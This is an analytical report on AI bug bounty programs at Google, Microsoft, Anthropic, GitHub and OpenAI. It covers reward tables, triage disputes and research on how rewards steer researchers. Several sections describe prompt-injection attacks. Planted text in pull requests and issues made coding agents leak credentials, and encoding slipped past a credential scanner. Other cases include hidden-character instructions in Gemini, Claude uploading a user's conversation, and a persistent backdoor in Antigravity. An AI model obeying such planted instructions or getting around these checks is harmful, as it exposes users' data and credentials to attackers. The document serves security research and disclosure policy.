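With the bonus factor of 1.5, Google pays $15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500 for the leaks and $20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000 for the account change. For an incomplete report, Microsoft pays a tenth of the amounts in its columns, so a leak with no click earns $800 in Copilot and $3,000 in the business program.

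The Microsoft figures could be higher if the zero-click leak from Copilot were classified differently. If a triager treated it as ordinary information disclosure, the award would be $12,000 at May's rates. In the business program, the leak would earn $60,000 if Microsoft decided that it crossed from one tenant to another. An attacker who emails a company from outside and receives its data in return has arguably crossed tenants, but the data may never reach another tenant if the attacker collects it on a private server.

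An attack can also do more than one of these things. If the instructions leak the inbox without a click and then add a rule that forwards future mail, Google's base reward rises from $15,000 for the leak alone to $20,000. Microsoft's Copilot program pays $8,000 with or without the forwarding rule.

Removing the need for a click adds $4,000 in Copilot and $10,000 in the business program, but nothing to Google's base reward for a leak. A researcher with time to improve a working one-click data theft should therefore try to remove the click if the product is Microsoft's, or to modify the victim's account if it is Google's.

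## How triage teams apply the rules

Google pays $15,000 for a leak of private emails only if a triager accepts the report. A triager can confirm that an attack works and still award nothing, because the vendors exclude flaws they already know about or consider part of the design.

### Clauses that leave a working attack unpaid

In the November 2026 rules for its Copilot program, Microsoft lists issues that "typically do not earn bounty awards". One entry covers publicly disclosed flaws that someone has already reported or that are "already known to the wider security community". Another covers "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations".

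Microsoft doesn't name those patterns on the program's page, so a researcher can spend a month on an attack and learn only from the rejection that it belonged to one of them. The clause is also somewhat at odds with Microsoft's FAQ, which otherwise lets outsiders earn awards for flaws that Microsoft has found but not yet fixed.

Such a clause makes sense because a company that is about to replace a faulty component gains little by paying for more ways to break the old one. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for the user's permission before running a command. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic announced "a remediation project for vulnerabilities bypassing the Claude Code permission modal" (the window requesting permission). It still welcomed reports, but warned that it was "likely that reports will be closed as duplicates" if the project would fix the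 vulnerabilities they described.

Under Anthropic's note, two researchers who found unrelated ways around the window could both go unpaid because of a fix that hadn't shipped. Anthropic names the class in advance, which saves researchers wasted work. But it sets no end date, and until the fix ships, attackers can use a bypass that researchers have little financial reason to report.

Vendors also reject reports of behavior they consider intended. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers this "the responsibility of the user" who turned the mode on. GitHub, which hosts more than 600 million software projects, applies the same idea much more widely. Its *Raising the bar* describes a model of "shared responsibility", in which a person who copies a malicious project, or gives untrusted text to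 an AI tool, has chosen to trust it. GitHub can't vouch for every project, so it has to leave some of the judgment to users. The argument is weaker when users can't see the text they are supposed to have trusted.

Microsoft can also reject, at its "sole discretion", any submission it places in an excluded category, "even if otherwise eligible for a bounty", so a Critical rating doesn't guarantee payment.

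### Flaws the vendor had already found

On April 3, 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan reported a way around Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to stop the agent from connecting to sites the user hasn't approved. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company said its own staff had found the flaw, published the fix on March 27 and shipped it to users on March 31.

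Outsiders can check the date of a public code change, so Anthropic had good grounds for not paying. Guan's other complaint is more persuasive. He says the flaw had been in Claude Code since October 20, 2025, yet Anthropic gave it no CVE number and didn't mention it in the release notes. Users who had relied on the sandbox for more than five months had no easy way to learn that it could leak.

Willison describes a web page that posed as a security check and got Claude to give away a user's name, home city and employer through the links Claude followed. Anthropic paid no bounty because, it said, it had already identified the flaw internally. The finders couldn't check this because there was no public record of the earlier discovery. Anthropic later stopped Claude's web tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

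Microsoft's FAQ would have favored the finders if the flaw was still unfixed when they reported it, but Google's exclusion of known issues would have counted against them. Anthropic's May 2026 policy promises an award for the first report received and doesn't mention flaws its own staff have found.

### Comment and Control

The best comparison of triage teams comes from an attack on three coding agents on GitHub. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project's page, or open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Many projects automatically run an AI agent when someone does either. The agent reads the stranger's text and holds credentials, such as the key to a paid AI service.

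Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, published on April 15, 2026, describes how instructions planted in text on GitHub made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials. Guan found the problem in Anthropic's agent, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Each agent ran commands that exposed the credentials and wrote the result back to GitHub, where the attacker could read it without needing their own server.

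| Agent | Where the instructions were | What the victim had to do | Vendor's first ruling | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Nothing | Critical, CVSS 9.3, later 9.4 | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue and its comments | Nothing | Accepted | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Assign the issue to the agent | Closed as "Informative" | $500, after reopening |

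Anthropic's agent copied pull request titles into the model's instructions and could run any command. Guan used a title to make the agent run a command that stole credentials, which it then posted as a security review finding. Anthropic rated the flaw Critical but told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the one command he had used and added security advice to the documentation.

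The fix blocks only one command, and Guan points out that other standard commands reveal the same information. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he says the attack still works in principle, although he didn't attempt a full bypass. He would rather Anthropic give the agent only the tools that a review needs.

Google accepted the report and added warnings to the agent's system prompt. The agent kept the same tools, so its safety still depends on the model following the warnings. In October 2025, Google's AI program listed a $10,000 reward for data exfiltration even in its lowest product tier. Guan's post doesn't identify the category Google used, so the $1,337 reward could mean that Google rated the harm as low or used a different reward table.

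GitHub had built the strongest defenses of the three. Its software removed credentials from the environment where Copilot ran commands, scanned the agent's uploads for anything that looked like a credential, and limited the sites the agent could contact. Guan got past each of these defenses. Other programs on the same machine still held the credentials, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the site limits had to allow uploads to GitHub so the agent could do its job.

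GitHub first closed the report as "a known issue" and said it was "unable to reproduce" the attack. The two reasons fit together poorly, though a company can know of a general weakness and still fail to reproduce one attack that uses it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had tried to keep these credentials away from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report and awarded $500 "as a thank you for the thoughtful submission", but did not concede that the flaw was serious. It called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

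### A Critical rating and $100

Anthropic's defense is mostly about who was responsible for preventing the attack, which a CVSS score doesn't measure. In the instructions for *Claude Code Security Review*, Anthropic warns that the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends that a project's maintainers approve any run triggered by an outsider. GitHub also withholds a project's credentials by default when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Guan acknowledges this but says some projects have changed the setting.

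On this view, the maintainers of an exposed project have ignored the instructions or loosened a safe default. But a security review is most useful for code from people the maintainers don't trust, so limiting the tool to trusted contributors gives up much of its value. Guan also says that Anthropic added the security advice in response to his report, so earlier users may not have seen it. According to The Next Web, none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE number, so people running older versions had no warning.

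The $100 matches the amount in Anthropic's later policy for reports that change its documentation, and that policy also treats GitHub Actions flaws as non-core. The policy dates from May 7, three weeks after Guan's post, and leaves earlier reports under the rules in effect at the time, so it didn't cover his report. Anthropic may have already followed the same practice before writing it down.

Even so, the $100 payment is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating. That is very little for a flaw that serious, and Anthropic had no reason to call the flaw Critical if the tool worked as designed and users were responsible for the rest.

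GitHub's current rules would probably help Guan. By November 2026, they included a section on the Copilot agent that excludes reports showing only that an issue's text can steer the agent. A report is eligible if the agent reaches a "repository, secret, or network resource outside the one it was assigned to", or if a prompt injection gets around enforced safety controls. Guan's evidence about the missing credentials was evidence of such a control, but a triager could still classify the weakness as already known. GitHub also now gives company merchandise instead of money for low-risk reports that lead to a fix, so a $500 thank-you payment is less likely.

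PromptArmor had a similar exchange with GitHub. Its *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes how planted text made the terminal version of Copilot download and run malware without asking for approval. GitHub confirmed the findings but ruled them ineligible for a reward, calling them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk".

GitHub's shared-responsibility argument supports this ruling, since the user chose to show Copilot the text. But under the November 2026 rules, unauthorized actions may qualify if they happen "without required user confirmation", which is close to what PromptArmor showed. Two careful triagers applying both principles could therefore reach opposite results.

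### Google's known-issues list for Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI agents, on November 18, 2025. Researchers found flaws in it within a day. Google published a "known issues" page with one entry for untrusted text that makes the agent leak data and another for untrusted text that makes it run commands. Google did not pay for reports that matched either entry.

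Adam Swanda reported a flaw to Google on November 19. Google replied the next day that it was "Intended Behavior" and linked to the list. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Swanda explains that a web page could imitate the special messages that Google's system prompt told the agent to follow strictly. The listed problem was slightly different because it involved leaks through images in the agent's replies, but he could understand why Google might treat every attack of this type as the same underlying risk.

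The best argument for Google's approach is that if a model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's, researchers can keep finding new routes for a stranger's text almost indefinitely. With a public list, they know not to look for more. Willison (2025) notes that Google was working on fixes for the listed issues.

The security company Mindgard also submitted a report on November 19, and its case was stronger. Its *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how a malicious project could plant a command that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled it. Google closed the report on November 21 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and wrote that "we already know about this issue".

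Mindgard objected that neither entry covered a permanent backdoor. The entry on commands applied only when the user had let the agent run some commands automatically. In it, Google asked people to "please file a report" if that setting was off, and Mindgard's attack worked with it off. Google reopened the report the same day.

On November 25, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the entry on data leaks. The entry had mentioned only leaks through previews of formatted text, but now covered "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means". Mindgard published its findings. Later that day, Google told Mindgard that it had passed the flaw to the product team, that the flaw seemed "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", and that the reward panel would take a closer look.

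Within a week, Google had described the flaw as intended, already known, and probably too minor to reward. It could believe all three, but they call for different responses, since a company should fix a known flaw but can leave intended behavior alone.

Google can point out that the attack works only after the user marks a project as trusted, and that Antigravity shows a warning at that moment that the agent may take unsafe actions. In an ordinary code editor, this would be a strong defense. Mindgard replies that Antigravity's AI features don't work in an untrusted project, so users have little choice. The warning also mentions leaked or lost data, which is much less serious than a backdoor that survives reinstallation.

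The meaning of "known" was also disputed. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Johann Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and found that they still worked in Antigravity. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google began listing the issues publicly after researchers started reporting them, and guesses that its security team was "caught a bit off guard" by the launch. If Google builds its list from incoming reports, the list is fair only if Google pays the people who reported the issues first.

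Google pays for some Antigravity flaws that begin with a prompt injection. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security reported one on January 7, 2026. According to *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, which he posted under the name danusminimus, Google accepted the report on January 24, marked the flaw fixed on February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26. The injection made the agent misuse a file-search tool, which passed text to another program without checking it. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's most restrictive setting, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*.

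Mindgard's attack also worked with every restriction Mindgard could find turned on, so defeating the strictest setting can't fully explain why the two reports were treated differently. The search tool's flaw was an ordinary programming mistake that engineers could correct by checking the input, which makes a report much easier to accept than one whose fix would require making an agent less obedient. Lisichkin also wrote to Google seven weeks after the launch, when Google's triagers probably had a clearer idea of what the product was supposed to do.

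### Invisible text in Gemini

Language models can read some characters that don't appear on a screen. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail used them to hide instructions in emails and calendar invitations that Gemini reads for its users. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* reported on October 8, 2025, that Google had declined to treat this as a security bug.

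Google's reason was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Social engineering means deceiving a person, which attackers also do with visible emails. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos's own page on the research, gives the example of an invitation that looks normal in the calendar but that Gemini reads out differently. The user gets false information, but the attacker hasn't yet taken any data or changed the account.

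This ruling is consistent with the AI program Google had announced two days before the news report. The program has no category for false information by itself, so a triager who followed the categories closely would have reached the same decision.

The reasoning is less convincing. People are supposed to resist social engineering by noticing that something is wrong, but they can't notice invisible text. The false statement also comes from their own assistant, not a stranger. Under its own 2023 criteria, Google accepted some injections only if the victim couldn't see them. BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, while Grok and DeepSeek didn't, so some protection was evidently feasible.

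Hidden text can do more than mislead. Embrace The Red reports that hidden instructions made Antigravity's agent run commands, and that a programmer reviewing the file wouldn't see them. Google's reply may be reasonable for an assistant that just summarizes an invitation, but "only" is too strong for a model that Google also builds into agents.

### Claude's file interface

On October 25, 2025, Rehberger reported to Anthropic that a malicious document could make Claude steal its user's data. Claude had recently gained the ability to run code with limited internet access, and the default settings let that code contact Anthropic's servers. Instructions hidden in the document made Claude save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a time.

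Anthropic closed the report within an hour. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the company called the issue "explicitly out of scope" because it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that safety protects people from accidents and security protects them from adversaries. On October 30, after he had published his account, Anthropic told him that such data theft was in scope after all and blamed a "process hiccup".

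Anthropic had some grounds for its first answer. Its documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending private information to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Claude's refusals also made the attack harder. It worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused it repeatedly until he surrounded the malicious code with harmless code. A hurried triager could easily have classified this as another jailbreak.

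But the stolen conversation belonged to someone other than the attacker, and Microsoft and Google use that test to separate security issues from content issues. Rehberger also proposed a fix that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, which is to let the code contact only the logged-in user's account. The written rules did not have to change for his report to get a different answer, because a triager had put it in the wrong category. SecurityWeek confirms that the correction followed publication.

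### Four rejected Copilot reports

Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot from the researcher John Russell, who disclosed them in January 2026. According to HackingPassion, the reports covered leaks of the system prompt, a way past file upload limits, and commands that ran inside the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft replied that the issues "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

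Microsoft's published rules support this decision because they exclude system prompt leaks and injections that affect only the attacker. A command that stays inside the attacker's isolated session harms nobody else. If it had reached another customer's session, the rules would have supported the opposite decision.

Russell found that Claude refused all of the same requests. The comparison is a fair criticism of Copilot's quality and suggests that Microsoft could tighten its restrictions, but it isn't evidence of harm to another user.

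### How much comes from the tables

The written rules explain the decisions on Russell's reports and on invisible text fairly well. Another triager at the same company would probably have rejected both, and a researcher who had read the rules closely could have predicted the rejections.

They do much less to explain the other disputes. GitHub, Google and Anthropic each reopened or reversed a decision even though neither the flaw nor the relevant severity rule had changed. GitHub responded to better evidence, Google to an objection about its own list, and Anthropic to a public complaint. Google edited its known-issues page during the Mindgard dispute, but only after reopening the report.

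Comment and Control gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake. The largest payment was 13 times the smallest, which came from Anthropic, the company that published a Critical score. Part of the difference is justified because the attack on Copilot needed someone to assign the issue and the three products had different defenses. But that can't explain why Anthropic paid the least for an attack that needed no action by the victim.

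For coding agents, triagers' discretion seems to explain most of the variation in outcomes once an attack has been shown to harm someone else. The rating tables matter more for screening out weaker reports, such as those in which a user has only manipulated their own chatbot. This judgment is based on a handful of cases that aren't a fair sample. Researchers are more likely to write about a decision that angered them than about a routine payment, and nobody outside the companies can count the reports that triagers handled correctly.

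The published rules themselves allow much of this discretion. When a vendor excludes flaws it already knows about, the outcome depends on what its staff knew and when, which only the vendor can see. Anthropic could support its decision on the sandbox flaw with a public code change made a week before Guan's report. A dated record of changes to Google's known-issues page would have let Mindgard check Google's decision in the same way.

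## What the rules do to researchers' effort

A vendor's rules may influence which flaws researchers look for. Higher rewards could bring more reports or better ones, and scope rules could shift attention from one class of flaw to another. If a vendor pays nothing for a class of flaw, researchers might publish their findings, sell them or drop them. Two large studies have measured the effect of higher rewards, but both concern ordinary software flaws. The evidence on AI flaws consists mostly of program totals and individual cases.

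### Rewards and reports on HackerOne

Economists measure the response to a reward by its elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% higher reward leads to about 2% more reports.

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made the first academic estimate of how the number of valid bug reports varies with the size of the bounty. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, for programs that had together received more than 50,000 valid reports. They compared reports and bounties for each program and month, controlling for the program's age, how quickly the company resolved reports, and the company's industry, revenue and fame (measured by Twitter followers). They put the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. In their main model, doubling the bounty went with about half an extra valid report a month,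 and the median program received four a month.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers work largely for reasons other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism. They probably underestimate the effect of money, as they acknowledge, because they had no measure of how serious the reports were. A company that paid more and got the same number of reports may have got more serious ones. Companies also set their own bounties, and if some raised them because reports had become scarce, higher pay would look less effective than it was. Ng worked at HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can attract researchers cheaply.

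HackerOne's program managers suggested from experience that newcomers want exposure and hardly respond to bounty size, while the best researchers have other options and respond more. The average response therefore doesn't describe either group well.

### Google's increase of July 2024

Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. The rewards had barely changed since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. Their comparison group was two Google programs whose rewards stayed about the same, one for open-source software and one for abuse. The abuse program handled Google's AI flaws at the time, so those flaws were in the comparison group.

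The table shows results for all vulnerabilities and for three overlapping groups of valuable ones. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". Tier 0 covers products where a flaw could have global impact. Wang and colleagues report the Tier 0 increase and the change in Tier 0's share of all bugs, which together imply the approximate figures in the last row.

| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
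|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or Critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The elasticity for all vulnerabilities is close to the HackerOne estimate, even though the two teams used different methods and data. The large numbers in the last two rows are much less certain. Tier 0 vulnerabilities rose from about six in 18 months to about 20 in six months, so a few productive researchers could account for much of the increase.

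The overall increase may not be due to the rewards. Wang and colleagues found no clear sudden jump in the total in July 2024, but they found one in Tier 0. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got a separate program that October, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained.

Google more than tripled its average payment for High and Critical flaws and received 55% more of them, a surprisingly small increase. The bigger changes were in which products people attacked and how good their reports were. The share of flaws in Google's ordinary products fell by half as the share in its most important products rose, which suggests that a reward table can redirect effort within a program.

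Researchers who had already taken part in the program found many of the additional valuable flaws. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who depend on the income and go where the pay is good, from incidental researchers, who stumble on a flaw while using a product and don't find more when the reward is higher. This could also explain why the total number of reports responds so weakly to money, even though bug hunters in a 2023 survey by Akgul and colleagues ranked it among their main motives.

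All six authors were affiliated with Google and used its private data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Their data also stops at the end of 2024, before AI tools and rival programs made trends harder to interpret. The numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit flaws seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones.

### Applying the estimates to AI flaws

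The elasticities vary too widely to predict much about AI flaws. Microsoft's top Copilot award for an AI flaw fell from $30,000 to $8,000, probably in May 2025. Microsoft would have lost about 24% of its AI reports if they respond to a cut as reports of Google's vulnerabilities as a whole responded to an increase, and about 83% if they respond like high-merit reports.

Microsoft could find out whether the cut affected reporting, because the top AI award for its business applications stayed at $30,000. It could compare monthly counts of AI reports in the two programs before and after the cut, much as Wang and colleagues did at Google. Microsoft publishes its total payments but not those counts.

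Reports of AI flaws may follow a different pattern. Sridhar and Ng found that programs receive fewer reports as they age, because people find the easy flaws first. The oldest quarter of programs got at least 2.5 fewer valid reports a month than the youngest quarter, other things being equal. Reports about an AI product may decline more slowly, since each new model or connection to another service can bring new flaws. Prompt injection also requires less technical skill than breaking a browser's defenses, so incidental researchers may find a larger share of AI flaws. Higher rewards would then do less to increase the number of reports.

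### Reports written by AI

Both studies describe a time when writing a report took human effort. By 2025, people were using AI tools to produce reports in bulk, and many of these reports were wrong. Wang and colleagues write that these "slop" reports sometimes increased reviewers' workload "to a critical degree".

A small reward is enough to make sending mostly bad reports profitable. Suppose it costs $1 to have a model write a report, and one in a hundred such reports earns $250. The sender receives $2.50 for every dollar spent. If a triager needs 15 minutes to reject a report, staff spend almost 25 hours rejecting bad reports for each good one. Losing reputation points deters only people who care about keeping their account.

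Automated reports are especially hard to handle for AI flaws, because a triager may have to try a prompt injection many times before rejecting it fairly. A vendor that paid even a small reward for every manipulated answer would encourage people to generate such answers automatically. This weakens the case for small fixed rewards for ordinary jailbreaks, which seemed more practical when a person had to write each report.

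Vendors and other programs have responded by changing what they pay for and what they accept. In spring 2026, Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and lowered many Chrome rewards. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) links the change to the growth in AI-generated reports and says Google wasn't trying to cut costs, since it expected its total payments to rise that year. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws found in widely used open-source software, paused submissions.

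Google's new rewards fit its own research, which found that paying more brings in more reports of the rarest flaws but has little effect on reports of other flaws. ThaiCERT describes the strategy as steering people toward complex flaws that still require human expertise. That may not work for long, since models such as Fable 5 are already strong at hacking. Some AI-assisted reports are now likely to be excellent, and a vendor that rejects reports because a model wrote them would lose the excellent ones too.

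Google's open-source program received 192 reports in 2025 and rewarded 62 of them, almost a third, according to heise online. A later surge led Google to pause product reports there in October 2026. If reports of genuine AI flaws arrive among thousands of invalid ones, researchers may wait longer for an answer, whatever rewards the program offers.

### What Google paid for AI flaws

Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, heise online reports. That was about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid across all its programs. It paid just over $3.7 million for flaws in Chrome, over $3.5 million for cloud services and over $2.9 million for Android and other devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

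AI's share of Google's abuse bounties grew quickly. In 2024, the whole abuse program, including AI, paid just over $290,000 for more than 250 valid bugs (Google, 2025). In 2025, Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws and $482,000 for other kinds of abuse, almost five times as much in total.

It would be tempting to credit the dedicated AI program, which opened that October with clearer rules and higher rewards. The published figures don't fit together well enough to do so:

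- By October 6, 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws under the older rules, which dated from 2023.
- It awarded over $400,000 for the Tokyo hacking event in April 2025.
- The new program paid $390,000 by the end of the year according to heise online, or $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the new program and $500,000 outside it. But that $500,000 is more than the $430,000 Google had reported for the whole period from 2023 to October 2025. With TechRadar's figure, the gap is even larger.

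Late payments could explain the difference. Google often decides rewards weeks or months after a report arrives, and its event totals grow afterward. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* covered an October 2025 event in Mexico, and Google's annual review later put that event's rewards at $566,000. Google may also have counted AI flaws that it paid for through other programs, such as Chrome's, but neither explanation is confirmed.

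If the $500,000 includes the Tokyo event, everyone else who reported an AI flaw under the older rules in 2025 shared about $100,000. The new program then paid almost four times as much in less than three months. But Google launched it alongside the Mexico event, where 38 leading researchers spent three days attacking AI, Android and cloud products. Some of the program's first payments may have been for flaws found there, so the new rules may not explain the whole increase.

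The events are the clearest evidence that a vendor can direct researchers' attention to AI. The Tokyo event lasted a few days and apparently produced almost half of the year's AI payments, at an average of about $5,700 per report. Google chose the participants and the target, so the result is weak evidence of how a published table affects people working alone. Still, a smaller company might achieve more by inviting a few dozen good researchers than by rewriting its rules.

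### OpenAI's first rewards

Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that a few days after OpenAI's safety program launched in March 2026, its Bugcrowd page showed two rewarded flaws and an average payment of $500. The page for OpenAI's security program showed 417 rewarded flaws since 2023 and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months.

Some months later, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reported that the safety program had rewarded six flaws in total, with an average reward of $250 over the latest three months. OpenAI pays at least $250, so everyone paid in those months must have received the minimum. The post is the only source for these figures, though Quinn's earlier count makes them plausible. It also says the program started in July 2025, eight months before the public launch. If that date is right, OpenAI may have run the program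 privately first, and six rewards would be a poor result for such a long period.

The post offers three possible explanations. Its author thinks the most likely one is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. The other two are that too few people know about the program, or that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. A fourth possibility is that OpenAI's teams moved the best reports to the security program, where they would count toward the larger total.

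The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Higher rewards would help if researchers know about the program but find it unattractive. They would achieve little if the flaws are rare or if triagers reject most reports. The number of submissions would help distinguish these cases. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest a lack of interest, while six from 2,000 would suggest strict triage or poor reports.

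The low average payment alone may discourage people. The program advertises up to $7,500, but a professional who sees that recent payments averaged $250 would probably choose another target. Someone who came across a hijacked agent by accident might be happy with $250, though.

### Whether scope rules move attention

The most direct evidence that scope affects reports comes from an appendix to Google's study. The abuse program's rewards had stayed about the same since 2022, but Google added AI products to it in 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the two comparison programs then received more high-merit reports, and that most of the additional reports were about the new AI products.

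So good researchers did report AI flaws once the products were in scope, but they may not have neglected other work to do so. The new products contained new flaws, AI tools were making flaws easier to find and report, and some of the researchers may not have taken part before.

Other findings suggest that researchers don't switch easily between programs. When Google raised the rewards in its main program, only a handful of people switched to it from the abuse and open-source programs. Google's security staff think the software in each program is too different for skills to carry over. Sridhar and Ng likewise found no significant drop in reports to existing HackerOne programs when new ones opened. A specialist in browser memory errors may therefore ignore a generous reward for prompt injection, at least in the short run.

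Switching between kinds of AI flaw should be easier, because someone who can write a jailbreak already has some of the skills needed to hide instructions in an email. The vendors' rules give that person a strong reason to work on email attacks instead, since a jailbreak earns nothing in the general programs. But no published study has followed the same researchers before and after such a rule changed.

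Researchers can also influence the rules. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public AI incidents and with academic work on AI security, and concluded that vendors tended to clarify their policies after researchers and the public had encountered the problems. They counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and 2025, more than half of them about scope or eligibility. If a vendor adds prompt injection to its scope because people are already reporting it, a later increase in reports may have little to do with the new rule.

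Academic researchers, most of whom don't depend on bounties, also concentrate on technical attacks that vendors tend to accept, such as extraction and poisoning. Payment rules alone are therefore less likely to explain why these attacks get more expert attention than harmful content.

### Where unpaid findings go

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says that many people share safety flaws on Twitter for entertainment, but gives no figures. The disputes over Antigravity, Claude and Copilot are firmer examples, because in each case a researcher published a finding after the vendor had turned it down or delayed. These cases don't show how often this happens, since a researcher who gives up usually leaves no public record.

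Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned content safety, the area that vendors are most likely to exclude. This is consistent with the evidence above, but the exclusions may have had little to do with how these incidents became public. The incidents came from a database that journalists, users and researchers contribute to, and it covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation as well as attacks. A user who posts a chatbot's offensive answer may never have considered sending it to the vendor. Offensive answers are also easier to notice and to explain to a newspaper than a leak of model weights.

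In a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, almost 25% said they had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. HackerOne sells disclosure programs, so it benefits from a high figure, and the survey predates the AI bounties. The fear is still relevant to AI companies, since more than a third of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample had no public reporting channel. Even among the policies that mentioned AI, only 67% contained a safe-harbor clause, which offers researchers some legal protection.

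For these people, a promise not to sue might do more than a higher reward. It also costs the vendor much less.

Researchers can also sell unreported flaws to exploit brokers. Wang and colleagues write that brokers' offers tend to be "orders of magnitude higher" than bounties, though for a much narrower set of flaws. Brokers would be interested in a reliable way to take over a phone, but probably not in a jailbreak that the vendor might block next week. 0DIN's modest prices suggest that the legal market for most jailbreaks is small. A zero-click attack on a widely used office assistant could be worth far more to a spy agency than the few thousand dollars some programs pay, but there are no public figures on such sales.

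Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that hackers report fewer flaws where they can profit more from crime. Sridhar and Ng found possible evidence of this in ordinary software. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. But banks may just have better defenses, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the differences are statistically significant.

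0DIN buys some findings that the vendors exclude, but its purchases don't show what the sellers would have done if 0DIN hadn't paid them. Someone who sells 0DIN a jailbreak for $500 might have emailed it to Anthropic for free, posted it online, or never looked for it.

No large vendor publishes how many reports it rejects in each class of flaw, so a class with few rewards could be one that researchers ignore or one that they report constantly without success. The reason for each rejection would also be useful. Among the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, eight excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the result reliably. A researcher who is told that an injection lacks impact has a reason to go back and show that it can steal an email, while one who is told that the model is behaving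 as expected can only dispute the decision, publish the finding or move on to other work.
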